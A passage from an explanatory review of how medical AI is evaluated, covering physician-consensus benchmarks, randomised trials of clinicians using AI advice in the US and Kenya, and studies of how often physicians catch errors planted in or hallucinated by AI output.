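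When Kaul and Khurshid attached the case report, Gemini chose the right answer. It also correctly rejected the drug for an invented patient whose pancreatitis appeared to come from alcohol, so the report had not led it to approve the drug in every case. Its mistake had been to treat the label as the full truth. A panel whose members had not read the report could make the same mistake, though its scepticism would be easier to defend than the example suggests, because one patient's recovery is weak evidence. An AI that recommended every treatment supported by a single favourable case report would do a lot of harm.

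Asking experienced clinicians doesn't necessarily add knowledge beyond published documents. Kaul and Khurshid found that about 86% of the criteria on clinical facts or decisions in HealthBench Professional came straight from a passage in a guideline or similar authority. Large studies find that physicians follow guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time in practice. Physicians sometimes depart from guidelines because their knowledge is out of date and sometimes for a good reason.

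An 87-year-old patient in the paper had swollen ankles, a side effect of her heart drug, diltiazem. She was taking furosemide for the swelling, and potassium pills because the furosemide lowered her potassium. Her physician replaced the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide. OpenEvidence recommended more furosemide and two additional drugs, a plan it described as guided by guidelines. If the panel had written its rubric from the heart failure guideline, the physician's plan might well have scored lower than OpenEvidence's.

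### What could replace or supplement consensus

Advice can be judged by patient outcomes instead of physician consensus, but a single patient's outcome is a poor guide to whether the advice was good. In the antiarrhythmic trial, 92% of the patients on the harmful drugs were still alive at the end, so a benchmark that scored each recommendation by that patient's survival would have counted "take flecainide" as good advice 92% of the time. To judge advice by outcomes, researchers need a comparison group, preferably one formed by random assignment.

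Kaul and Khurshid therefore propose testing whether AI can predict the results of completed trials. Such a test would have favored an AI that predicted flecainide would increase deaths, whatever cardiologists thought. The researchers acknowledge that trials measure average effects, often in unrepresentative patients, and that an AI may already have read the published results. Similar tests are rare. Among 4,609 published evaluations of LLMs in medicine, Kaul and Khurshid counted 16 reusable benchmarks about treatment that used real outcomes.

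Confirmed diagnoses are easier to collect. A biopsy or blood test can prove a panel wrong, as the anaemia results in Kano did. But a correct diagnosis doesn't show which treatment is best, and more accurate detection may not help patients. Trials of screening for breast, prostate and lung cancer found smaller benefits than doctors had expected, partly because some of the disease that screening finds would never have caused harm.

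Another option is to have reviewers check the AI's reasons before they mark an unfamiliar answer wrong. Gemini's reversal on ivacaftor suggests that this can work when the evidence is attached. Reviewers would also have to ask what kind of evidence it is, because there were strong reasons for using antiarrhythmic drugs too: extra beats were associated with sudden death, and the drugs suppressed them. A reviewer would have caught the error only by asking whether anyone had compared deaths with and without the drugs. This kind of checking takes far longer than ticking items on a rubric.

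Finally, researchers can keep the disagreement in the standard instead of voting it away. Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, had seven resident physicians each read 360 medical dialogues and list three possible diagnoses. They then scored an AI relative to how well the physicians agreed among themselves:

relative score = average agreement between the AI and each physician ÷ average agreement between pairs of physicians

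Here agreement means two lists share at least one diagnosis. A score above 1 means the AI agrees with the physicians more than they agree with one another. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.16, GPT-4o 1.13 and Llama-405B 0.92. Newer models have replaced all three, but the method doesn't depend on the model. It avoids penalising an AI for differing from one physician when the other six differ from that physician too.

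An AI can score above 1 without being more accurate than the physicians. Suppose 60% of physicians would diagnose disease A and 40% disease B, each naming only one. Two random physicians agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). An AI that always answers A agrees with a random physician 60% of the time, so it scores 0.60 ÷ 0.52 = 1.15, even if every patient has disease B. An AI that gives the correct diagnosis scores zero if none of the physicians gave it. Kopanichuk and colleagues offer a fairer way to handle disagreement, but their score rewards conventional answers just as a vote does.

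Borgohain and Mariathas also favour keeping all the physicians' labels, so that researchers can separate answers that every physician rejected from answers that a minority supported. This requires more than two graders per case, and most HealthBench cases had only two.

### Why researchers still need panels

The antiarrhythmic trial needed about 1,500 patients to answer one question about one group of drugs, and NOHARM alone lists thousands of possible actions. Nobody will run a trial on whether to tell a woman with a urinary infection to come back if she develops a fever, yet leaving out that advice could hurt her. For most such questions, physicians' judgment is the only standard a hospital has.

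Panels also have a reasonable record where researchers could check them. Kaul and Khurshid accept that a majority is usually closer to the truth than the average clinician, and later trials confirmed the RAND panel's ratings of neck artery surgery wherever they tested them. Some parts of an answer can't be checked against an outcome, so people have to judge them, such as whether a chatbot broke bad news kindly or respected a patient's wish to stop treatment.

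There is also a practical reason to use physician consensus as the standard. When an AI's advice departs from what three specialists consider essential, today it is more likely to have left something out than to have improved on their judgment. Most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions of this kind, and a benchmark that treated every departure as a possible improvement would miss them.

Physician consensus will occasionally mark down an answer that is right to depart from it, and the harm this does depends on how people use the score. A few unfairly lost points will seldom change which tool a hospital chooses, but if a company trains its next model to maximise the score, the model may learn to repeat the panel's mistakes. Researchers can limit the harm by dating each rubric, publishing the individual ratings and sending well-supported departures to further specialists before counting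 them as errors. In 1988, such a review might have led someone to ask for trial evidence that flecainide saved lives.

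## Do physicians with AI advice make better decisions than those without it?

A benchmark such as NOHARM scores what an AI tool writes, but patients receive the care their clinician chooses. Researchers test whether AI advice improves those choices by giving it to some physicians and not to others, then scoring both groups the same way. The early trials on written cases had mixed results, and the newest found a modest gain. With real patients in Kenya, reviewers found fewer errors when clinicians had AI, but patients' outcomes did not clearly differ.

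### The first trials, with GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a late 2023 experiment in which 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, as well as their usual references, while the other half had only the references. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the whole answer, so the result reflects the reasoning as well as the diagnosis.

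The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The researchers also ran the cases through GPT-4 alone three times, and its median score was 92%. Access to GPT-4 barely improved the physicians' scores, even though GPT-4 alone could score much higher.

The trial was too small to show that GPT-4 didn't help the physicians. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 4 points worse with GPT-4 to 8 points better. Sánchez points out that this excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone outscored the physicians without AI, but the size of its lead was also uncertain, at anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

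Goh and colleagues suggest that prompting explains part of the gap. They had refined their prompt over several attempts, while 14 of the 50 physicians had used an LLM once or never. Physicians may also have stuck with their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. The trial didn't test any of these explanations.

Goh also led a second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), on managing patients rather than diagnosing them. Management questions often have no single right answer. If a scan happens to show a 2 cm nodule in the upper lung, an immediate biopsy may suit a patient who is unlikely to come back, while repeat scans may suit one with a limited life expectancy. The researchers randomly assigned 92 physicians to work on five cases with or without GPT-4, revealing the information in stages as in a real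 case.

This time GPT-4 helped. Physicians who had it scored 43.0% on average, compared with 35.7% for those without it, and GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. After adjustment, the gain was 6.5 points (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). This interval overlaps with the one from the diagnostic trial, so the two results may be closer than the labels "no effect" and "effect" suggest.

The scoring probably favoured the GPT-4 group. Graders gave points for good decisions but took none away for bad ones, so a physician could score higher by listing more decisions. When the researchers adjusted for answer length, the group's advantage shrank to 3.7 points. They judged that 7.7% of answers written with GPT-4 could have caused severe harm, about the same as the 7.5% of answers written without it. Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. The extra time to think may explain some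 of their advantage, although most of it remained after the researchers adjusted for time.

### NOHARM's trial with 101 physicians

In April 2026 Wu and colleagues ran a larger trial with a much newer model, using the NOHARM cases. They recruited 101 board-certified generalists, mostly internists, family doctors and emergency physicians, from academic and community practices across the United States. Each physician wrote management plans for six cases, two under each of three conditions:

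- *Conventional resources*: internet search and medical references, but no AI.
- *AI-assisted*: a chat window with GPT-5.4, at the time the strongest model on the benchmark when asked for concise, complete advice.
- *Any resource*: whatever the physician liked, including chatbots and specialised clinical tools.

The study produced 606 plans, 202 per condition. Every physician worked under all three conditions, so the researchers could compare each physician's performance across them, and a few unusually good doctors could not tilt the result towards one condition. The researchers varied the order of the conditions in case physicians learned something in one that helped in the next. They then scored the physicians with the same rubrics and automated grader used for the AI models.

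Physicians did better in both conditions with AI than with conventional resources. The gains were modest, and the assisted physicians scored below many AI systems working alone.

One reason is that some physicians didn't use the AI. The chat records cover 222 plans by 72 physicians, so it seems 29 of the 101 never sent GPT-5.4 a message, although the researchers had assigned each of them two cases with it. The difference grew when the researchers regrouped the plans by whether the physician had used the AI. That comparison is weaker evidence because the physicians chose whether to use it. Those who didn't may have been less thorough in general or had harder cases.

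Physicians who opened the chat sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and sending more was not associated with a higher score. They left many of the model's appropriate recommendations out of their plans, so getting more advice from it would not have helped unless they also used it.

### Why both lists together beat either one

Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added every recommendation GPT-5.4 gave them to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4 as the physicians had used it.

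An invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose there are ten appropriate actions, all equally important. The physician lists five of them and the AI lists seven. Four are on both lists, so together they cover eight. Each also recommends one thing the patient should not have, and these two mistakes are different but equally serious. The table gives the precision, recall and F1 of each plan, the measures that NOHARM uses.

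| Plan | Appropriate actions | Inappropriate actions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 5 | 1 | 83% | 50% | 63% |
| AI | 7 | 1 | 88% | 70% | 78% |
| Both lists | 8 | 2 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The combined plan contains both mistakes, so its precision is the lowest of the three. It still has the highest F1 because the physician included an appropriate action that the AI had left out. If all five of the physician's appropriate actions had already been on the AI's list, the combined plan would have had seven appropriate actions and two inappropriate ones, and its F1 would have been 74%, lower than the AI's alone. Combining the lists therefore helps only if the physician and the AI leave out different actions. The trial's result means that they often did.

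The calculation includes all of GPT-5.4's recommendations, good and bad, so the result doesn't mean that the physicians' judgment of the advice added anything. Including everything works because most serious errors on NOHARM are omissions, which a longer list can repair. In a clinic, a longer list also means more tests, appointments and expense, but the panel rated only medical harm to the patient. Physicians may have left out some of the advice because they thought it wasn't worth the trouble.

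The automated grader was strict about implied actions, so it may also have scored the physicians too low. A busy doctor is more likely than an LLM to write "treat and recheck" and assume that the reader knows the rest. A generalist had originally asked for a specialist's help on each of these questions, so AI had more to offer than it would in a routine visit.

The three trials used different cases and scoring, so only the comparisons within each row are meaningful:

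| Trial | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, GPT-4 (median) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management, GPT-4 (mean) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| NOHARM, GPT-5.4 | Lowest | Modestly higher | Many systems higher still |

Physicians with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone in any of the three trials. But all three used written cases, in which someone had already talked to the patient, examined her and decided which facts mattered. Those tasks make up much of a doctor's work, and the trials did not test whether the AI could do them.

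### Fewer errors at Penda Health

The best evidence from real patients comes from Penda Health, the Kenyan clinic company described earlier. Each time a clinician there finishes a field in the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or prescription, a tool called AI Consult uses GPT-4o to review what she has written so far and shows her a colour. Green means no concerns, yellow means advice she can choose to open, and red means a serious problem she must acknowledge before continuing. She decides whether to change anything. Most of the users are clinical officers with a three-year diploma, so the results may not apply to physicians.

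In early 2025 Penda switched the tool on for a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI. They rated four parts of each visit on a five-point scale, on which 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error. The main results cover seven weeks in March and April:

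| Type of error | Reduction with AI | Visits with AI per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 11 |
| Tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

The last two columns together imply that the raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without AI and 49% with it, and diagnostic errors in about 35% and 29%, respectively. So the tool prevented a useful number of errors, but most remained.

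The 13% reduction in treatment errors was the combined effect of AI Consult and a management campaign to get clinicians to use it. In the first month, clinicians who could see the red alerts left them unresolved nearly as often as the other group, whose alerts the software recorded but didn't show. The reduction in treatment errors that month was only 4%, which could be chance. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts, compared with 40% among those who couldn't.

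Clinicians with the tool also triggered fewer red alerts over time. The share of their visits that triggered one on the first check fell from 45% at the start to 35% by the end, while the rate in the other group stayed at 45% to 50%. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning. The clinicians may have learned better medicine, or partly how to write notes that avoid red alerts.

A similar doubt applies to the ratings, because the panel saw only the notes. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with AI and 490 without. If a clinician told a mother when to bring her child back but didn't write it down, a rater could count that as an error. A tool that prompted the clinician to record the advice would remove the error without changing the child's care, so longer notes could consistently favour the AI group. The raters also agreed poorly about whether a visit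 contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). That is less worrying for the comparison, because raters who don't know which group they are scoring should make random mistakes about equally in both.

OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

The researchers also looked for a benefit to patients. In phone calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered.

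### The 2026 trial and its patients

Four days after that study ended, a trial focused on patients' health began at Penda. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They randomised officers instead of patients because what an officer learns from the AI in one visit can affect the next. This design is called *cluster-randomised*, with each officer's patients forming a cluster. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits to develop the tool but had no part in the research.

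The main outcome was *treatment failure* within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two family physicians independently judged each reported event, with a third to settle disagreements. Neither the callers nor these physicians knew who had used AI.

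Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without AI (2.0%). But when the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so this difference could also be due to chance.

The adjusted and unadjusted results can differ in direction because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other group, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. Suppose that without AI, treatment fails for 3% of patients at a clinic with sicker patients and 1% at a second clinic, and that AI cuts these rates to 2.7% and 0.9%. If 70% of the AI group but only 40% of the other group attend the first clinic, the overall failure rates are 2.2% with AI and 1.8% without. AI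 would look worse overall even though it reduced failures at both clinics. The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, and it does not rule out a modest benefit.

A panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. Officers with AI had about 70% higher odds of a better rating for their diagnosis, their treatment plan and the completeness of their notes. This fits the earlier study, but both are limited because the raters saw only what the officers wrote.

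The researchers also checked some specific decisions, and AI made little difference to them. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics with AI and 79% without. Officers with AI diagnosed new high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they assessed, compared with 5.5% for officers without it. They started treatment in 17% of those newly diagnosed patients, compared with 24% for the other officers. All these differences could be due to chance, and some of the groups were small. Still, if better treatment plans meant much better treatment, some of these decisions should have improved. The cost of antibiotics did fall measurably, by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the LLM cost 4 cents.

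### Why better ratings may not mean healthier patients

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Few medical interventions halve the failure rate across all the conditions a clinic treats, so the trial could miss a smaller benefit that was still worthwhile.

Most patients in primary care get better even if their clinician makes a mistake. Suppose AI prevents a treatment error in one visit out of 14, as in the earlier study, and that one in 50 of those errors would have led to a treatment failure within two weeks. Then AI prevents about 1.4 failures per 1,000 patients, and the failure rate falls from 2.0% to 1.86%. A trial would need around 300,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, before any allowance for clustering. The one in 50 is a guess, but the example shows how a trial that measures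 patient outcomes can miss a real reduction in errors. Hospital admissions and deaths are rarer still, and University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* puts the number of patients needed to detect a modest effect on them at more than 100,000.

Some benefits also appear too late for a 14-day follow-up to detect. For example, untreated high blood pressure rarely causes a stroke within two weeks. Michigan Public (2026) reports on Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard a whoosh in an infant's heart and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a defect. She credits the AI tool and says she would have missed it "on any other day". If she had sent the child home, he might well have seemed fine when a research assistant called. A single story can't show how often this happens, but the trial's main outcome could easily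 miss such cases.

Patients' behavior after a visit is also an awkward measure of quality. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received an inappropriate drug went elsewhere for care, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suspect that patients were happier when they got the medicine they expected. If so, a tool that reduces needless antibiotic prescriptions could improve care and still lead more patients to go elsewhere.

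In the 2026 trial, the officers often didn't fully follow the tool's advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of these responses unjustified. Since it approved of nearly all the alerts, it was probably objecting mainly to officers ignoring good advice or following only part of it.

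The comparison group may also have been unusually good. Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback. Because the trial began so soon after the earlier study at the same company, some officers without AI had probably spent the previous weeks using it. Anything they learned from it would have reduced the difference between the groups.

These results do not prove that AI Consult helps patients. The confidence interval runs from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so it includes zero effect. But a large benefit within two weeks is unlikely, and so is a large increase in failures. There were 14 deaths or hospital admissions with AI and 17 without, far too few to rule out rare but serious harms.

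### What an average hides

A trial that compares average results measures how many decisions AI improved minus how many it made worse. It doesn't show whether clinicians caught the AI's errors.

Suppose physicians working alone get 300 out of 1,000 decisions wrong, and an AI gets 150 wrong. Physicians who copy the AI every time will also get 150 wrong. A trial would show that AI advice halved their errors, even though they caught none of the AI's mistakes. Now suppose they would have got 60 of those 150 decisions right without help. Copying the AI then corrected 210 errors and introduced 60 new ones. If the physicians had kept to their own judgment in those 60 cases, only 90 errors would have remained, but the average error rate doesn't show this missed improvement.

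Physicians who ignore all of the AI's advice will neither benefit from it nor adopt its errors. The small gain in the 2024 diagnostic trial is consistent with physicians having disregarded both good and bad advice.

The Penda studies provide little evidence on whether clinicians catch bad advice, because the tool rarely gave any. The panel judged 42 of the 1,000 red alerts to be somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. The tool more often failed by missing errors. In the 2025 study, raters found a treatment error in 34% of the visits where AI Consult's final treatment rating was green, though the raters disagreed often enough that some of those errors are debatable. In one safety report, a clinician had prescribed a drug that is unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy, and the tool failed to suggest a safer alternative.

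To measure how often clinicians notice such failures, researchers have to know which advice is wrong before the clinician sees it. The most direct way is for researchers to insert errors into the advice.

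## Do physicians catch the AI's errors?

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., *NEJM AI*, April 2026) reports a trial that measured how much errors planted in ChatGPT's advice lowered physicians' scores. The trial ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the output critically.

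Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six case vignettes and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual references. Half of the physicians got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which advice each participant had received then scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

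| Measure | Sound advice | Flawed advice in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages understate the effect of the errors, because the group with flawed advice got sound advice in half of its cases. If its members did as well as the other group on the cases with sound advice, they chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with planted errors.

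Some physicians never saw the errors, because only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. If the other 30% got 90.5% of their diagnoses right, those who consulted it would have been right in about half of the cases with planted errors. This estimate is rough, since the physicians who asked for advice may have been less sure of themselves, and some may have asked about only a few cases. It suggests that many physicians rejected a wrong recommendation and many others accepted one.

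The trial can't show whether AI training and access to medical references made a difference, because every participant had both. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) nevertheless concludes from the trial that neither made a difference. The trial also had no group working without AI, which is one reason people dispute how to interpret the drop. A later trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to reduce it.

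### False research summaries

Summarizing medical research is the most common use of AI in the AMA's survey, and these summaries can be wrong too. Yesil Science's *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (2026) describes an experiment in which 20 emergency and trauma physicians at four German hospitals each read four research abstracts written by GPT-5. Half of the abstracts contained accurate claims, and half contained false ones with plausible explanations.

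The physicians said they would act on 31 of the 40 accurate abstracts (78%) and 23 of the 40 false ones (58%). They rejected the other 17 false abstracts (43%). They gave the accurate abstracts an average accuracy rating of 3.15 and the false ones 2.88, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

Physicians who choose this way only slightly raise the share of accurate abstracts among those they act on. Half of all the abstracts were accurate, compared with 57% of those the physicians said they would act on. If only one abstract in ten were false, the same habits would raise the accurate share from 90% to about 92%, and the physicians would also reject more than a fifth of the accurate abstracts. The experiment recorded only what physicians said they would do. In a clinic, some might have looked for the full paper before changing a patient's treatment.

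### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers also need to measure how physicians respond to good advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, use two measures from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues. For both, the physician answers alone, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final answer.

*Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the physician switched to the AI's answer, counting only cases where the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right.

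Among cases in which the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, *relative self-reliance* is the share in which the physician kept the original answer.

A physician who always copies the AI scores 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and one who always ignores it scores the reverse. The ideal is 100% on both. Neither measure counts cases where the physician's first answer and the AI's advice were both right or both wrong, because switching from one to the other could not have made the answer better or worse.

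Chanda and colleagues applied these measures to 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Of these physicians, 20 had at least ten years' experience after residency. All 46 answered 16 multiple-choice questions each, for a total of 736 decisions. The AI was CORA, a retrieval-based tool the researchers built. It searched dermatology guidelines and a textbook, and an open-weight LLM, Llama-4 Scout, wrote the answers. The researchers didn't tell the physicians that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

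With CORA, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, 8 stayed the same and 1 did worse.

The published counts also show how often the physicians and CORA were right before anyone changed an answer:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473 | 48 |
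| Physician wrong at first | 171 | 44 |

When the physicians' first answer was wrong and CORA's was right, they switched to CORA's answer in 110 of 171 cases, an AI reliance of 64.3%. When their first answer was right and CORA's was wrong, they kept their own in 31 of 48 cases, a self-reliance of 64.6%. They switched more often when CORA was right than when it was wrong, but they still made the wrong choice in more than a third of the cases in each group.

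The physicians' final answers were right in 608 cases. They would have done better by copying CORA, which was right in 644 (87.5%). If they had always known whether to trust CORA's answer or their own, they would have gotten 692 right (94%).

Physicians corrected none of the 44 cases in which both they and CORA were initially wrong; all 110 of their corrections came when CORA was right. They therefore ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases in which CORA was wrong, or 34%. This is much lower than their self-reliance of 64.6% because it includes the cases in which their own initial answer was also wrong. The 34% is more relevant to a patient whose doctor has just received wrong advice.

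In 17 of the 23 cases where a physician changed a right answer to a wrong one, CORA had given a wrong answer. In the other six, CORA agreed with the physician's original answer, and the physician changed it anyway. Perhaps something in the cited passages raised a doubt, or the physicians reconsidered on their own.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Before giving a final answer, the physicians had to say whether each passage CORA cited contained enough information to support its answer. Chanda and colleagues told them to judge this separately from whether they thought the answer was right. Physicians changed their minds much more often when they found at least one supporting passage:

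| | Switched to CORA's right answer | Gave up their own right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one citation seemed to support CORA | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 15 of 23 (65.2%) |
| No citation seemed to support CORA | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 2 of 25 (8.0%) |

Self-reliance, the share of cases in which physicians resisted wrong advice, was 92% (23 of 25) when no citation seemed to support the advice, but only 34.8% (8 of 23) when one did. The samples are small, so the confidence intervals are wide, at 79% to 100% for the first figure and 17% to 53% for the second. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

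When CORA's answer had no apparent support, physicians also rejected it in 33 of the 50 cases where it was right and would have corrected them, so some of their resistance to wrong advice was a reluctance to change their minds at all. When a citation did seem to support CORA, they were nearly as willing to follow a wrong answer as a right one.

Physicians have reason to give weight to citations. On questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when a majority found a supporting citation and 65.8% when they did not. But a cited passage can be about the right disease and drug without containing the fact that settles the question, and physicians often failed to notice when that fact was missing.

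The study can't establish that the citations caused physicians to change their answers. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have read the passages more generously. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly vary the quality of the citations, and no group saw the answers without citations. They acknowledge both limits, along with the small number of wrong answers.

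Physicians in the study may have examined the sources more closely than they would in a clinic. They had to rate every passage before continuing, and the software highlighted the relevant sentences. A doctor who uses a retrieval-based tool between appointments can accept an answer without opening any citation.

### Errors in messages and medical information

When AI drafts a reply to a patient, the physician can miss an error and send it. In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues tested how often this happens with 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites of a hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the study. Each physician received 18 simulated patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions.

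On average, physicians missed the error in two-thirds of the faulty drafts. For each draft, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed it, and only one physician fixed all four. Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unchanged, so at least four others must have edited it and left the error in. A hospital that counts edited drafts as checked would have counted these drafts as successes.

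The physicians did not realize how much they had missed. In the study's survey, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

Junior clinicians found even fewer errors in a *npj Digital Medicine* study published in September 2026. They worked through simulated patient encounters with medical information from GPT-4o, some of it hallucinated. Ashoo reports that they detected 15.8% of the hallucinations and that 13% of participants found none. The clinicians did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. This matters for emergency and intensive care, because a hospital might otherwise hope that doctors catch the dangerous errors and miss mostly harmless ones.

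### Discharge summaries for real patients

No patient could be harmed in the portal and hallucination studies, but a trial at a children's emergency department measured what clinicians changed in documents for actual patients. Yesil Science's *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned 153 children to two groups. Staff prepared one group's discharge documents from the usual template. For the other group, an LLM running on the hospital's own computers wrote a draft, which a clinician reviewed and signed. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

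Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. The LLM had added 22 statements without support in the child's record, and clinicians removed 18 (82%). It had also spelled out 22 abbreviations wrongly, and clinicians caught only 6 (27%). An abbreviation can have several plausible meanings. "PE", for example, can stand for physical examination or pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs).

Clinicians signed the AI-drafted documents with 20 of the 44 errors still in them, or about one error for every three documents. Reviewers considered none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records seriously consequential, but with only 58 AI-drafted documents, the true rate of serious discrepancies could still be as high as about 5%. Families understood the children's care about equally well with either kind of document, so the AI drafts showed no clear benefit on that measure to offset the errors.

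Clinicians can also make a draft slightly worse. In a South Korean study summarised in JUCM, an urgent care medicine journal, six emergency physicians worked on discharge notes for 50 cases. On a scale from 1 to 5, the AI drafts they edited scored 4.23 for completeness, compared with 4.34 for the unedited drafts and 4.03 for notes they wrote themselves. The physicians may have cut details they thought unnecessary. Still, edits are a poor measure of corrections, since an edit can remove something useful as well as something false.

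### Mammograms and chest problems

Radiologists worked with computer suggestions long before LLMs existed, and researchers have studied how wrong suggestions affect them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions and made some wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced graded 20% correctly, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%.

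In a randomised vignette study, Jabbour and colleagues tested visual explanations, which highlight the part of an image that influenced the AI and could show a clinician that it had relied on the wrong area. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and the explanations did not remove the effect.

### The lung pathology trial

A newer trial seems much more encouraging. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI system that reads microscope slides of lung tissue. Eight pathologists read 658 cases. In some they had to decide whether a tumour was malignant, and in others where it had started or which type of cancer it was. Each pathologist read every case twice, once with the AI and once without, with a four-week break between rounds.

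The pathologists were right 83.2% of the time without AI and 91.7% with it. Among 5,264 pairs of readings, only 32 (0.6%) went from right without AI to wrong with it, while 477 (9.1%) went from wrong to right.

Losses were rare mainly because the AI was rarely wrong. Its prediction was incorrect in 120 of the 5,264 readings (2.3%). Since all eight pathologists read every case, these readings probably came from 15 cases. The pathologists reached the right diagnosis in 26 of the 120 readings (21.7%) and matched the AI's wrong diagnosis in 93 (77.5%).

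Even so, the AI probably misled the pathologists only occasionally. In 81 of the 93 wrong diagnoses that matched the AI's, the same pathologist had also been wrong without AI. In the other 12, the pathologist had been right without it, so the AI's prediction may have caused the error. Some of these 12 could also be due to inconsistency, because pathologists who read the same slide twice do not always repeat their diagnosis. In total, 32 diagnoses were right without AI and wrong with it, and in the other 20 the pathologist did not adopt a wrong AI prediction, which suggests that inconsistency does play a part.

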